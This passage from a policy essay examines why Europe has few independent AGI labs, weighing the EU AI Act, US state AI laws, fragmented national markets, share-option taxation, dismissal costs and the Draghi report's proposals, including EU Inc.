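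The industrial gap is even older. Twenty years ago the three biggest corporate spenders on research were Ford, Pfizer and General Motors in the United States, and Mercedes-Benz, Siemens and Volkswagen in Europe, according to Silicon Continent. Technology companies have since replaced all three in the United States, while Europe's top three are still mostly carmakers. European caution may be older than any of these laws, as ITIF could argue, but the effect of a general attitude is much harder to test than the effect of a law, and repealing the AI Act would not remove that caution.

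The United Kingdom left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act and has no equivalent law. Independent AGI labs have still not clustered in London, which suggests that the Act is not the main obstacle. Britain has Ineffable Intelligence, the clearest European case, but Mensch and LeCun both set up in Paris. The comparison is weaker evidence about data protection, because Britain kept its own version of the GDPR.

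The Act also gives a lab little reason to move abroad. Its enforcement powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A lab that moved from Berlin to San Francisco would face the same duties as soon as it sold its model to a German customer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, as has Mistral. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

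Such rules could still protect large companies from small ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators of AI models. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) compares this proposal with what EU law already requires. A company of Anthropic's size can afford evaluators more easily than a new rival. Since most of the large companies are American, applying the same rules to every company may help preserve the American lead, even though the rules did not create it.

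American labs also face rules at home. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and the state requires reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025.

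California's penalties are much lighter than Europe's. A company with a turnover of $10 billion risks a fine of up to $300 million under the AI Act and up to $1 million per violation in California. The American labs also developed before these laws existed, so their presence in California does not prove that such rules are harmless to a new lab. But labs now face regulation in the United States as well as in Europe.

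### Twenty-seven markets

A European start-up that expands across the EU faces 27 sets of company, tax and labour law. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. Critics point out that the IMF inferred these barriers from how little the countries trade with each other, so the estimates also include differences in language and taste that governments cannot remove.

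The tax treatment of share options probably matters most to an AI lab, because so much of its researchers' pay is in shares. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. A researcher might use options to buy shares for €10,000 when they are worth €110,000. If the country taxes the €100,000 gain immediately at 45%, the researcher owes €45,000 but may be unable to sell the shares for years. Other countries wait until the researcher sells. Taxing the gain immediately makes options less attractive, and because the rules differ, a company with staff in several countries needs a different plan for each. The venture firm Index Ventures found that employees owned about 10% of late-stage start-ups in Europe and about 20% in the United States.

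Differences in company law are a smaller obstacle for a lab, which has to incorporate in only one country. Investors bear more of the cost, because they need local lawyers to check each country's rules on shares and voting rights. Some European founders avoid the problem by setting up a parent company in Delaware, whose law American investors know. This makes the company legally American, though its research can stay in Europe.

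Language differences once divided the European software market, and they still complicate sales and customer support. They should matter less for language models, since one model can answer in Polish, Greek and Finnish.

Public procurement in Europe remains national. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. To reach a similar sum, a European lab would have to win contracts from several defence ministries, each with its own procedures. Such contracts are small compared with a frontier lab's costs, but they could help a young company show investors that it has customers.

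Market division is most convincing as an explanation for the earlier growth of American internet companies, whose profits later paid for AI research. These companies grew large in a single home market before they entered Europe, while European companies had to deal with several countries much sooner. Spotify and the Dutch travel site Booking.com grew large despite these barriers, but neither became rich enough to fund a frontier lab.

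### The cost of stopping a failed project

Olivier Coste, a technology entrepreneur, and Yann Coatanlem, an economist, argued in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024) that a company considering AGI research should ask what it would cost to stop, because the research is likely to fail. They estimated that a large company that restructures pays about 7 months' salary per employee laid off in the United States, 31 months' in Germany and 38 months' in France.

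These costs affect risky projects much more than safe ones. If *p* is the chance of success, a project breaks even on average when:

$$\text{return if it succeeds} = \frac{\text{running cost} + (1 - p) \times \text{cost of dismissals}}{p}$$

The table shows the return a two-year project would need, in years of salary per employee, if its failure meant laying off all its staff.

| Project | United States | Germany | Difference |
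|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of success, salaries only | 2.3 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 20% chance of success, salaries only | 12.3 | 20.3 | 65% |
| 20% chance of success, with compute at three times salaries | 42.3 | 50.3 | 19% |

A German company would therefore have good reason to choose a safe project, such as improving a diesel engine, while an American one could take a bigger risk. Coste and Coatanlem suggest loosening dismissal rules only for the best-paid employees, who need the least protection and do most of this research.

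The last row shows one weakness in applying the argument to AI. Most of a frontier lab's spending goes on compute, and a lab that rents its chips can stop renting them on much the same terms in either country. The disadvantage remains, but it is far smaller than in a project whose main cost is staff.

The estimates also come from large companies with many long-serving employees. A common rule of thumb for severance in Germany is half a month's pay for each year of service, so someone dismissed from a start-up after two years would get one month's pay. Dismissal costs are therefore a weak explanation for the lack of independent labs. They are a better explanation for the reluctance of companies such as Volkswagen or Siemens to open their own AGI labs, as Google and Meta could.

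Research on employment protection gives mixed results. Rachel Griffith and Gareth Macartney found that multinational companies filed more patents in countries with strong protection but did their more radical work where protection was weaker, which supports Coste and Coatanlem's argument. Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian found that innovation rose in American states after they made it harder to dismiss staff unfairly, perhaps because staff took more risks once they were less likely to lose their jobs over a failure. Denmark and Switzerland have fairly flexible dismissal rules but no large independent AGI lab, so flexible rules alone are not enough to produce one.

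### The Draghi report and the proposed EU company

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that brought many of these complaints together. It called for €750–800 billion of extra investment a year. It also found that 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad. For technology companies, it proposed simpler digital rules, more public computing power for AI, a larger research budget and an agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA's budget was $4.1 billion in 2023, more than ten times that of the EU's nearest equivalent.

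By September 2025, the EU had fully carried out about 11% of the report's 383 recommendations, according to the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank in Brussels. That month Draghi asked for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the 2026 amendment introduced one. The gigafactories and the Scaleup Europe Fund address the shortages of computing power and finance. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for research from 2028 to 2034, less than the €200 billion Draghi wanted.

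Draghi also proposed a single EU-wide legal status for innovative companies. In March 2026 the Commission proposed a company form based on this idea, called EU Inc. Founders could register a company online within 48 hours, for less than €100 and with no minimum capital. Companies could offer one share-option plan throughout the EU, and employees would pay tax only when they sold the shares.

The option plan would help a lab that cannot match American salaries in cash, and a common legal form should make European companies easier for foreign investors to understand. But labour law would remain national, so an EU Inc. in Munich would still have to follow German rules when it dismissed researchers.
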